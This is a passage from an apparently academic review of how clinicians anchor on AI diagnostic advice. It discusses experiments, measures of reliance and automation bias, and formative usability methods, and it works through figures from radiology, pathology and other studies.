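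Rastogi and colleagues deliberately misled participants about an AI's accuracy. They asked 47 people, recruited online, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which this was true. In the test, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct answers. Participants rejected those eight wrong answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% when they had 25. The researchers conclude that people need time to move away from an anchor.

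Their second experiment, with 479 people, supports this less well. The researchers gave participants some facts about the students that they withheld from the AI. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 62% of the time. People who saw its answer were right only 38% of the time, even with 25 seconds. Those who were also told that the AI's confidence was low were right 44% of the time. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group, because the AI's correct answers helped people about as much as its wrong ones hurt them. Given this and the null results of Röseler and colleagues, it would be unwise to assume that a few more seconds will stop a clinician from anchoring on AI output.

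Even a genuine accuracy figure can mislead. Von Felten and colleagues trained two versions of a program to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever, one on equal numbers of cases and the other mostly on dengue. The dengue-heavy version scored 95% on its training data but 73% on a balanced test, while the balanced version scored about 82% on both. They then gave 46 lay people advice from both versions, and half of each version's advice was wrong. When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced version and 12% with the dengue-heavy one.

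The participants had apparently noticed that something was wrong, and so they ignored a lot of good advice. Yet the dengue-heavy version still doubled the odds that they would choose dengue after seeing the advice. Over time they also chose dengue more often before seeing it, although they had read that the disease was very rare in Europe. Clinicians might resist this better, but the result suggests that distrusting a system is not enough to avoid being influenced by it.

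Language models raise a further problem because, as Rosbach and colleagues note, the human-like style of chatbots can elicit inappropriate trust. A model can word a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, so fluent wording does not show that a diagnosis is accurate.

A clinician could correct a false impression by checking the output, but checking takes time. If a careful second look takes two minutes, a radiologist would spend about 67 hours on second looks for each false reassurance she could catch, at the earlier rate of one in 2,000 mammograms. Lieder and colleagues have argued that stopping close to an anchor can be a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. That may be true for a radiologist with a long list of scans to read, but a patient whose cancer she misses is unlikely to agree.

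### Why not just follow the AI?

A clinician who is less accurate than the AI may do best to follow it every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that human-AI teams have done worse than the AI alone in many studies. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. If she always follows it, she gets 70 right. If she follows it in 70 cases picked at random, matching how often it is right, she gets only 58 right, 49 by following it and 9 by overruling it.

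Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss caused by relying on AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. If an ideal reader could have spotted all 30 of the AI's errors from the evidence, this clinician's whole shortfall comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues also criticise the usual definition of overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice. A clinician decides sensibly if she accepts advice that has a 95% chance of being right when her own answer is much less likely to be right, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

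Some researchers would avoid the problem by dividing cases between radiologists and AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, the best design gives cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Rajpurkar and Topol propose a similar division in which both handle some cases together, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

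An AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right about a particular patient, so always following it can lead to avoidable errors. Suppose it is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, but 50 of those patients have an unusual form of the disease, and it is right in only 30 of the 50. A clinician who would be right in 40 of them should trust her own judgement on those patients and follow the AI on the rest, which raises the total to 960. To do that, she has to recognise the unusual form, and the AI's answer must not already have changed how she reads the scan. If she cannot recognise it, she will probably do better to follow the AI.

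## How anchoring is measured

Most measures of anchoring compare a clinician's answers before and after she sees the AI's output. A study that records only the final answer cannot distinguish a pathologist who moved to the AI's estimate from one who would have given that number anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of reliance measures, points out that studies which show the advice from the start cannot measure changes of mind.

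### Numerical estimates

For numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and her final estimate is 40%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the AI's, which gives a weight of 0.5. Staying at 20% would give 0, and adopting the AI's estimate would give 1. A final estimate of 10% would give −0.25, because she moved away from the AI's estimate, and 80% would give 1.5, because she moved past it.

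The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If a clinician starts at 40%, the AI's estimate is 42% and she ends at 45%, the weight is 2.5, although she has barely changed her mind. If she and the AI agree from the start, the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore often drop the close cases and cut off values below 0 or above 1, which can change the result. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people's average weight on a human expert's advice was 0.44 after both adjustments. Fitting one weight to all the rounds together gave 0.55, partly because this method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate.

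Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. If half the pathologists ignore the AI and half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone moved halfway towards the AI's answer, but the copying is more worrying. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) addresses this by counting how often people changed their answers, then measuring the weights only among those who did.

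A normalised version of the measure always lies between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The first example still gives 0.5. But this version ignores direction, so a pathologist who starts at 20% and receives advice of 60% scores 0.75 whether she ends at 50% or overshoots to 80%. If she moves away from the advice, to 10%, she scores 0.17, as if she had relied on it a little. If her first estimate matches the AI's and she then changes it, she scores 0.5 wherever she ends up.

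The third method is a regression across many cases:

final estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × first estimate + *b*₂ × advice

Here *b*₂ is the AI's weight. Cases where the AI's estimate is close to the first reading cause no trouble, and researchers can allow for differences between people. However, *b*₂ can be well above zero even if the AI had no influence. If a pathologist reads the same images twice without ever seeing the AI's estimates, her second readings will still resemble those estimates, because both resemble the truth. If the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and her two readings and the AI's estimate each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the regression gives the AI a weight of 0.42. If half the variance of her error recurs in the second reading, because she tends to misjudge the same images in the same way, the weight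 is still 0.21. The normalised weight has the same problem, and it averages 0.5 when the errors are fully independent and equal in size.

A control group that makes its second estimate without the AI would show how much of the apparent weight is of this kind. Asking for the final estimate straight after the first also helps, because the pathologist will have had little chance to reread the image, but it may encourage her to stick to her first answer.

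### Yes-or-no decisions

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can sort them into eight patterns. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, give the count for each pattern. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. The participants then saw the same photographs again with advice from a made-up AI, which was correct for 18 of the 21.

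| First judgement | AI output | Final judgement | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 411 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 44 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (positive consultation) | 784 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (negative consultation) | 174 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 284 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,848 |

The rate of negative consultations depends heavily on the denominator. The 174 negative consultations are 3% of all 5,439 answers, but 54% of the 322 answers where the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong, which are the only cases where a negative consultation can happen. Positive consultations make up 51% of the 1,530 answers where the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right.

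Participants gave a wrong final answer in 585 of the 777 cases with wrong advice, so the overreliance rate was at most 75%. In 411 of those 585 cases, they had already been wrong before they saw the AI's advice. With three possible diagnoses, some may have chosen a different wrong answer from the AI's. Participants rejected correct advice in 1,030 of 4,662 cases, an underreliance rate of 22%. Some researchers combine the two rates into a single score for appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that this score is the same as accuracy in a yes-or-no task with fixed advice.

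Hedman and colleagues report an accuracy of 75% with the AI, but the counts in the table give 70%. The mismatch comes from cases where the AI was right, so the figures for wrong advice are more reliable.

Two further measures are ratios of odds. Technological impact is the odds of a right answer with the AI divided by the odds without it. In the eardrum study these were 3,824 to 1,615 and 3,454 to 1,985, so the ratio is 1.4, and a value above 1 means that the AI helped overall. The automation bias ratio compares negative consultations with the cases in which people kept a right answer against wrong advice:

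automation bias ratio = [174 / (5,439 − 174)] / [148 / (5,439 − 148)] = 1.2

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, regard a ratio near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. This is very lenient because the ratio equals 1 when wrong advice overturns half of the right answers it could overturn. (They write that it equals 1 when people never resist wrong advice, but by their formula it would then be infinite.) The most experienced doctors in the eardrum study scored 0.9, although their accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues still concluded that wrong suggestions had not misled these doctors.

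The table also shows roughly how often people change their answers for other reasons. When the AI agreed with a right answer, participants still abandoned it in 284 of 3,132 cases (9%). The reversal rate after wrong advice was 54%, so the AI probably caused most of those reversals. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs with wrong advice were harder, and people were probably less consistent about them.

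### The pathology study

Rosbach and colleagues used most of these methods in their experiment on tumour cell estimates. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same patches, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a countdown gave them 10 seconds each for half of the patches. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the patches and often badly wrong on the rest.

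With the AI, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They called an estimate correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the threshold to the AI's side, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The AI reduced the average error, but the switches it seems to have prompted did slightly more harm than good. The threshold makes this an odd measure of influence, because a change from 26% to 24% counts as a switch but a change from 60% to 30% does not.

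The study's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 negative consultations as a share of all 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other specialties, and see this as a sign that the effect is robust. But a rate calculated over all estimates depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. If, say, the participant had been right and the AI wrong in 100 cases, the rate among those cases would be 38%. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were, and without that number the 7% is a poor guide to how well pathologists resist wrong advice.

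The regression gave a weight of 0.55 to the first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The average normalised weight was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as moderate anchoring. A weight of this size could be sensible if the AI was about as accurate as the pathologists. Nobody made a second estimate without the AI, and after two weeks the pathologists probably had to judge the images afresh. Some of the 67 switches and some of the AI's weight in the regression may therefore reflect ordinary variation between two readings of the same image rather than the AI's influence.

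The same doubt affects the finding on time pressure. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it, and the normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Hurried people may well rely on the AI more, but the time limit also made unaided estimates less accurate. A regression gives less weight to a noisier first estimate and more to the AI's, even if the AI's influence hasn't changed. Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, because the average error in negative consultations was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. But each group had 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

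The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference does not by itself show that pathologists could partly tell good advice from bad, because sorting the cases this way puts many of the participants' worst first estimates in the group with good advice. Participants would tend to correct those estimates on a second look, and so move closer to the AI's estimate, even without the AI's advice.

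The normalised weight was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15. This may be because experienced staff resist the AI more, or just because their estimates vary less between readings. People who felt more confident after an assisted estimate had moved their estimates further towards the AI's, but agreement with the AI may have caused the confidence.

The AI very likely influenced these pathologists, since their accuracy improved. The study does not establish how large the influence was or how much of it was a mistake. Comparing them with a group that did both rounds without the AI would have resolved much of the uncertainty about its size.

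### Discrimination and threshold

Accuracy can fall for two reasons that need different remedies. Suppose a radiologist working alone flags 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy breasts, but with the AI she flags 60% of cancers. She may have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or she may distinguish them as well as before but want more evidence before she flags anything.

Signal detection theory separates these. Let *H* be the share of cancers she flags and *F* the share of healthy breasts she flags, and let *z* convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

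*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Discrimination is *d*′, and *c* is the threshold, with higher values for a more reluctant reader.

| | Cancers flagged | Healthy breasts flagged | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With AI, stricter threshold | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| With AI, worse discrimination | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure *d*′ and threshold separately. After training, the analysts' *d*′ rose by 0.36, with no clear change in threshold. The threshold mattered because they trained on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught them to answer "AI" more often.

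In a small chest X-ray study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to read 180 images with and without boxes around suspected lumps. The boxes simulated an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. With the boxes, one radiologist's sensitivity rose from 67.5% to 80.8%, but specificity fell from 95.0% to 76.7%. These figures imply a drop in *d*′ from 2.10 to 1.60 and a much lower threshold, so the radiologist found more lumps by flagging more images, both with and without lumps. Another radiologist showed a milder version of this pattern, while the third discriminated better with the boxes. All three had a sensitivity between 79% and 81% with the boxes, very close to the simulated AI's 80%.

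These measures need many cases. If a radiologist flags every cancer, *z*(*H*) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. A perfect score on 10 cancers then counts as 95% and a perfect score on 20 as 98%, so *d*′ partly depends on the number of cases in the test.

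Pooling cases can also hide anchoring. A "benign" label may make the radiologist stricter and a "suspicious" label more lenient. Across all cases, the two shifts can cancel out in *c* and appear instead as a change in *d*′, which will be an increase if the AI is usually right. Researchers can avoid this by analysing each label separately, but then they need enough cancers that the AI has labelled benign.

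### Agreement and influence

Clinicians often agree with an AI because both are right. Campagner and colleagues tried to distinguish this kind of agreement from the AI's influence, using data from four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians, but the numbers for the individual studies add up to 314. Of these, 274 took part in a study of endoscopy videos. In all four studies, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice.

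In one of the studies, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 120 knee MRI scans. They were right 79% of the time alone, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Their final answers agreed with the AI's in 71% of cases, but this is weak evidence of reliance, because two readers with those accuracies who made independent errors on a yes-or-no question would agree 67% of the time without communicating. The radiologists changed only 6% of their answers.

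Campagner and colleagues propose an influence index, which is the rise in agreement with the AI between the first and final answers, corrected for chance agreement. It was 0.27 for spinal X-rays, 0.18 for heart tracings, 0.13 for endoscopy and zero for MRI scans. The X-ray figure comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The zero is puzzling, because when they divide the MRI results by the radiologists' expertise and the type of AI support, every group has a positive index, from 0.04 to 0.15. The index rises whether clinicians move towards right or wrong advice, so it measures persuasion rather than benefit.

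Participants stuck to their own answers more than they deferred to the AI. The ratio of correct advice rejected to correct advice accepted, called "self-anchoring bias", was 6.9 for MRI and 1.9 for endoscopy. The method may have contributed, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. These results could therefore understate the AI's influence in a hospital where radiologists see its output first.

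Another of their measures, appropriate influence, is harder to defend. It compares the amount of appropriate reliance with what chance would produce. When a clinician and the AI are both initially right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises, so a radiologist who was already certain and correct gets no credit. The chance calculation also assumes that confidence always goes up or down, so people whose confidence stays the same can appear to do worse than chance. The score of −0.59 for the MRI study may partly reflect this.

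Campagner and colleagues did not correct for the large number of comparisons they made, and they advise other researchers to choose a few suitable measures instead of using them all.

### What reliance measures miss

Sivaraman and colleagues think researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They object to treating reliance as a yes-or-no matter, and they argue that a study may give the AI an unrealistic role. A doctor may consider a treatment suggestion carefully in an experiment, but in the hospital it may appear after she has entered her order, when it is of little use. The AI's task may also be only a small part of the doctor's task. She may also use the AI in ways nobody planned, such as using its explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or to talk to a patient.

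Sivaraman and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour matters and then make the setting as realistic as possible. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they do for real patients, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. Sivaraman and colleagues would still use reliance measures where those fit the task.

An experiment outside medicine supports the point that accepting and rejecting AI advice are not the only options. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when nothing was at stake, access to AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by 30 percentage points. Their accuracy also fell by 17 points. A doctor might withhold judgement by ordering another test. A study that forces doctors to choose a diagnosis cannot detect whether the AI has made them less likely to withhold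 judgement.

The objection is strongest for tools that suggest several diagnoses, such as chatbots. It is weaker for a tool that assigns a mammogram category, because whether the radiologist follows a wrong "benign" directly affects the patient. An AI that also helps her explain results to patients may be worth having, but a missed cancer is still just as serious.

### Watching how clinicians check

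Process measures record what clinicians do before they answer, such as how long they look at an image, where they look and whether they ask for more information. Unlike a questionnaire about trust, these measures can show whether a clinician checked the AI's output.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the eyes of 56 medical students and doctors as they looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could click a button to open a card that suggested where to look and what signs to look for. When the advice was wrong, participants with the button switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more often than those without it, and spent longer on the X-ray. They also seemed less likely to adopt wrong advice without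 checking it, though Han and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. Since the card told people where to look, some of the extra looking may have come from following its instructions.

Longer viewing can be hard to interpret. Matsumoto and colleagues found that, on X-rays where a box correctly marked a lump, radiologists reached the lump 1.3 seconds sooner with the box but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But every radiologist read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so greater familiarity with the task could explain some of the difference in time. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI looked longer at the lesions, covered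 less of the breast, and were more accurate.

Eye tracking can show that a radiologist only glanced at a mammogram, but it cannot show whether she anchored on the software's category 3 rating after studying the mass. Her eye movements would look like those of any careful reader, so detecting the anchoring would require comparing her rating with the one she would have given without the software.

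## Formative evaluation: interviews, walkthroughs and prototype tests

Measuring anchoring requires a working system and many cases with known answers. Designers usually have neither while they are still making basic decisions, such as whether the radiologist sees the AI's category before or after the mammogram. Instead, they watch a few clinicians for signs of anchoring, such as a radiologist reading the AI's output before looking at the image, or agreeing with it without being able to say why it is right. Designers can't use these signs to estimate how often anchoring will happen, but they can use them to identify which part of the design encourages it.

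### Watching clinicians work

In a contextual inquiry, researchers watch people do their normal jobs and ask questions as they go. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of anchoring that used this method at a Danish eye department, where doctors screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Since 2018, software has coloured each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many small lesions it detects. The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them for about four hours each.

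When the software marked all of a patient's photographs green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each one instead of about 15. But the software detects only two signs of diabetic damage, so a green photograph can still show a diseased eye. One doctor recalled a green photograph that showed a large tumour. Another doctor, who was critical of the software, said he ignored the colours unless they were all green, in which case he went through the photographs quickly. He was also unsure what determined each colour.

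Bach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it looks more like automation bias, since the doctors were checking less themselves. Some of the hurry may have been sensible, because healthy eyes are probably quicker to read. The study shows that the colours changed how doctors worked, but it doesn't show whether they missed anything as a result.

Observation can also show whom the AI's advice will reach. Before building any prototypes for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and recommended a plan, which the group discussed and a senior clinician approved. If a trainee had read an AI suggestion beforehand, the senior clinician might mistake it for the trainee's own opinion, a problem that testing the tool with one doctor alone would not reveal.

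Task analysis turns observations like these into a list of steps, with the information and decision involved in each. A radiologist opens the examination, compares it with earlier ones, looks at each view, chooses a category and signs the report. The analyst marks where the AI output appears and what the radiologist should have decided by then. If the AI's category is visible in her list of waiting patients, she has seen it before she does any of these steps. Task analysis can find this opportunity for anchoring before anyone writes software, though it cannot show that anyone will anchor.

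### Inspection by experts

In a heuristic evaluation, a few experts check the screens against general design principles, such as using terms consistently and making actions easy to undo. They might notice that the suggested category is in larger type than the patient's history, or that the screen doesn't show how uncertain that suggestion is.

A cognitive walkthrough follows a single task from start to finish. At each step, the evaluators ask whether a user would know what to do, notice the right control and understand what happened next. For AI decision support, they can also ask whether the user has had a reason and a chance to form their own view. If the user can see the software's reasons only by clicking a small link, the evaluators may conclude that a busy radiologist who agrees with the software's category will never click it. This is still a guess, made by people who are not under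 the same time pressure.

Rizvi, Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support*, compared inspection with user testing. Their software helps trauma teams decide when to start drugs that prevent blood clots in patients with brain injuries. Starting these drugs too early can worsen bleeding in the brain. The software applies a clinical guideline and does not use machine learning. Three evaluators inspected it, starting with screenshots, and five trauma clinicians thought aloud while working through nine scenarios in a test version of the hospital's record system.

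| Who found the problem | Distinct problems |
|---|---|
| Evaluators only | 17 |
| Clinicians only | 43 |
| Both | 6 |

All 12 problems that the team rated major or catastrophic came from the sessions with clinicians. The clinicians also found an endless loop in the ordering process, which screenshots were very unlikely to reveal. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of user testing, because 11 of the 66 problems came from the test system rather than the product. It is still a good reason not to rely on inspection alone.

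The most common complaint, with 17 problems, was a lack of supporting evidence. Clinicians disagreed with some of the thresholds and asked for citations. Designers should welcome these requests, since the clinicians may be trying to check the advice. But citations can also add to the risk of anchoring. In *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, a simulation trial of software for patients with internal bleeding, Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) found that citations made people trust a language model's answers more. Citations could do the same for a wrong answer if nobody reads them.

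### Thinking aloud with a prototype

In a think-aloud test, a clinician works through cases with a prototype and says what she is thinking while researchers record her voice and the screen. They can note whether she gives her own assessment before looking at the AI's, whether she changes her plan right after seeing it, and whether the reasons she gives concern the patient or just repeat the AI's output.

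After observing the rounds, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 doctors in specialist training to plan treatment for four difficult sepsis patients, with AI help available at any time for three of them. At least two researchers marked every hypothesis, doubt and plan in each transcript. They also recorded which AI information the doctor had seen and, if it had clearly influenced the doctor, what part it played. This is a careful way to find where AI affects a doctor's reasoning, but it will miss any influence the doctor doesn't notice or mention.

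With a chatbot, the clinician decides what to ask and when. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 American clinicians use one on two complicated cases drawn from real patient records. They showed five of the clinicians 14 other ways to display a recommendation, including tables, cards and graphs. Nobody used a voice interface in the study, but in discussion the clinicians thought spoken answers would work badly for decisions, because a listener can't skim them or easily switch to the patient's notes.

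In 70% of encounters with the chatbot, the clinicians skimmed its answer for a drug name, a number or a sign that they were right. One doctor stated a complete antibiotic plan, asked about the dose of one drug and stopped reading once the dose appeared. The doctor described looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". This resembles confirmation bias rather than anchoring on the AI, because the doctor already had a plan. The danger is that a doctor who stops reading early will miss a sound objection further down the answer.

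The 70% figure is rough. An AI program coded the transcripts five times, and its labels for how a clinician had read an answer often differed between runs. The agreement score was 0.33, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher also coded everything by hand and decided the final labels.

Seven of the clinicians used the chatbot however they liked. The other five first had to write a note to a specialist and then use it as the prompt. These five examined the answers more critically, checking whether the chatbot had identified the main problem and objecting to the order of its steps. Writing the note may have helped by making them think the case through first. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the researchers guided the five more closely, so the note may not have been the cause.

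*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports a prototype test with 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype showed patients' test results over time, with a coloured bar for the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus. Several participants looked first at the amount of virus in the blood and the count of the immune cells it attacks, as they would without AI. Wu and colleagues call these results "cognitive anchors", meaning familiar reference points rather than AI output. It is mildly reassuring that these participants started with the patient's data.

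More worryingly, one participating clinician said they would open the AI's explanation only when its risk level disagreed with their own impression. This saves time, but a radiologist who glances at a mammogram and agrees with the AI's incorrect "benign" rating would have no disagreement to prompt her to look further.

The study could not show whether clinicians would follow the AI, because no model was running. The researchers had assigned low, medium and high risk levels to three example patients, and told participants not to treat them as real predictions. The study was better at finding simpler faults. For example, the time axis numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, so some clinicians could not work out when a test took place.

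### Near-live tests

In a near-live test, someone plays the patient and the clinician uses the prototype during an otherwise ordinary consultation. *Developing and testing the usability, acceptability, and future implementation*, on a primary care tool, explains that thinking aloud tends to find superficial problems, while near-live testing can find deeper problems with workflow. Researchers can use both methods in turn. *Increasing efficacy of primary care-based counseling for diabetes prevention* describes how a diabetes-prevention tool went through a scripted think-aloud test with seven clinicians, a revision, a near-live test with six others and a second revision.

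*Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes a near-live test of an AI tool for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Fifteen Swedish primary care doctors each examined a simulated patient and chose when to use the device, a skin microscope connected to a phone. The timing matters for anchoring because a doctor who has already made up her mind about the mole can compare her own judgment with the AI's answer. But the doctors thought aloud only while using the device. To see whether it changed their minds, researchers would need to ask for their opinions just before they used it.

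A few researchers go further and watch real appointments. Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools*, recorded three clinicians during six visits for coughs and sore throats. The software used simple scoring rules, not AI. All three clicked past its opening alert to get to their notes, and something interrupted their use of the tool in every visit. In half the visits, the patient's history made the researchers doubt that the score applied.

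The clinicians said they used the score more to explain the risk to patients than to discover it. If doctors use an AI tool in the same way, its output may often arrive too late to anchor or correct their judgment. Six visits are too few to establish how common this is.

### What ophthalmologists thought of three countermeasures

Designers can also ask clinicians about possible remedies before building them. Bach and colleagues made a prototype of the Danish screening software with three changes:

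- It hid the AI's colours until the doctor had recorded a diagnosis.
- If the doctor found something abnormal, it asked her to write down her reasons before it showed the AI's result.
- If she found nothing and the AI had found something, it showed her what the AI had found.

Six ophthalmologists, five of them from the earlier interviews, went through the prototype with the researchers. Three thought it would make diagnoses more accurate but slower, while the other three could not imagine their diagnoses becoming more accurate. Four thought the third change was the most useful for catching things they had missed, though several felt that the software would be checking up on them.

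The doctors worried most about time. Two said that without the colours they would have to examine every photograph for longer, and another rejected written reasons because they would slow everything down. One said that "efficiency is king today". The researchers did not measure accuracy or speed, but these opinions suggest that a hospital under pressure might switch such features off.

The prototype also had a problem that the doctors' opinions could not reveal. When neither the doctor nor the AI found anything, the prototype displayed a banner saying that the AI had found no lesions. The researchers included the banner because doctors found such agreement comforting, but when both have missed a tumour, it gives the doctor another reason not to look again.

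### Questionnaires about usability and trust

Many formative studies end with a questionnaire. The best known is the System Usability Scale, which *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* describes as ten general statements, some positive and some negative. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the five positive statements, researchers subtract 1 from each answer, and for the five negative ones, they subtract each answer from 5. They add up the results and multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one scores 75.

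The score is not a percentage, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* treats 68 or more as acceptable and 80 or more as excellent. The brain-injury software averaged 77.5, although Rizvi and colleagues had found two catastrophic problems in it. That average is also imprecise, because it came from only five clinicians and had a 95% confidence interval of 57.6 to 97.4.

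Software can score high on the scale even when its users anchor on the AI output. None of the ten statements is about whether the output was right or whether the user checked it. One is "I felt very confident using the system", and a radiologist who has just accepted a wrong category may strongly agree with it. A safer design could even score lower. If hiding the category until the radiologist has recorded her own reading made the software seem more cumbersome, and it lost one point on each of three statements, the score would fall by 7.5.

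Trust questionnaires measure whether people find a system reliable or would depend on it. High trust is a problem only if the system does not deserve it, so researchers have to compare the answers with the system's accuracy. In the HIV study, the prototype averaged 4.33 out of 5 for usability and 3.96 for trust, and some participants who rated their trust highly gave little reason for it. People who report low trust may still rely on a system too much. The Danish doctor who criticised the software would presumably have rated it poorly, but he still hurried through the green photographs.

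Confidence ratings have the same weakness. According to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI tool diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, but their confidence did not track whether the tool was right.

Measuring usability and reliance in the same study would help. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. Sixteen participants, from students and nurses to chief physicians, judged the risk of death for kidney patients or of premature birth for pregnant women. Each assessed five cases with the AI and five without. The researchers collected ratings of usability, trust, workload and confidence, timed the assessments and checked their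 accuracy.

With the AI, participants reported less mental effort and more confidence, but they were about as accurate as without it. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but it does not establish anchoring, because the effects of good and bad advice may have cancelled out. The version without AI was a plain, static summary of the patient's record, so a better display could explain some of the reduced effort.

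### What a small test can miss

Richardson and colleagues give five as the typical sample for a usability study. The usual justification is a formula for the chance of seeing a problem at least once. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, each participant has a 1 − *p* chance of not running into it. The chance that all *n* participants avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one runs into it is

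1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test with five users has an 84% chance of revealing a problem that affects 31% of people, but only a 30% chance of revealing one that affects 7%. Reaching an 84% chance for the rarer problem would take about 25 users. If the problem is a confusing label, designers can fix what they find and test again with five more people, but missing a rare, dangerous error is more serious.

The formula assumes that the participants resemble the people who will use the product. Four of the five clinicians in the brain-injury study rated themselves as experts with technology, so they may not have struggled where others would. The formula also doesn't estimate how common a problem is once someone has seen it. If one of five radiologists tested accepts a wrong category, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 72%.

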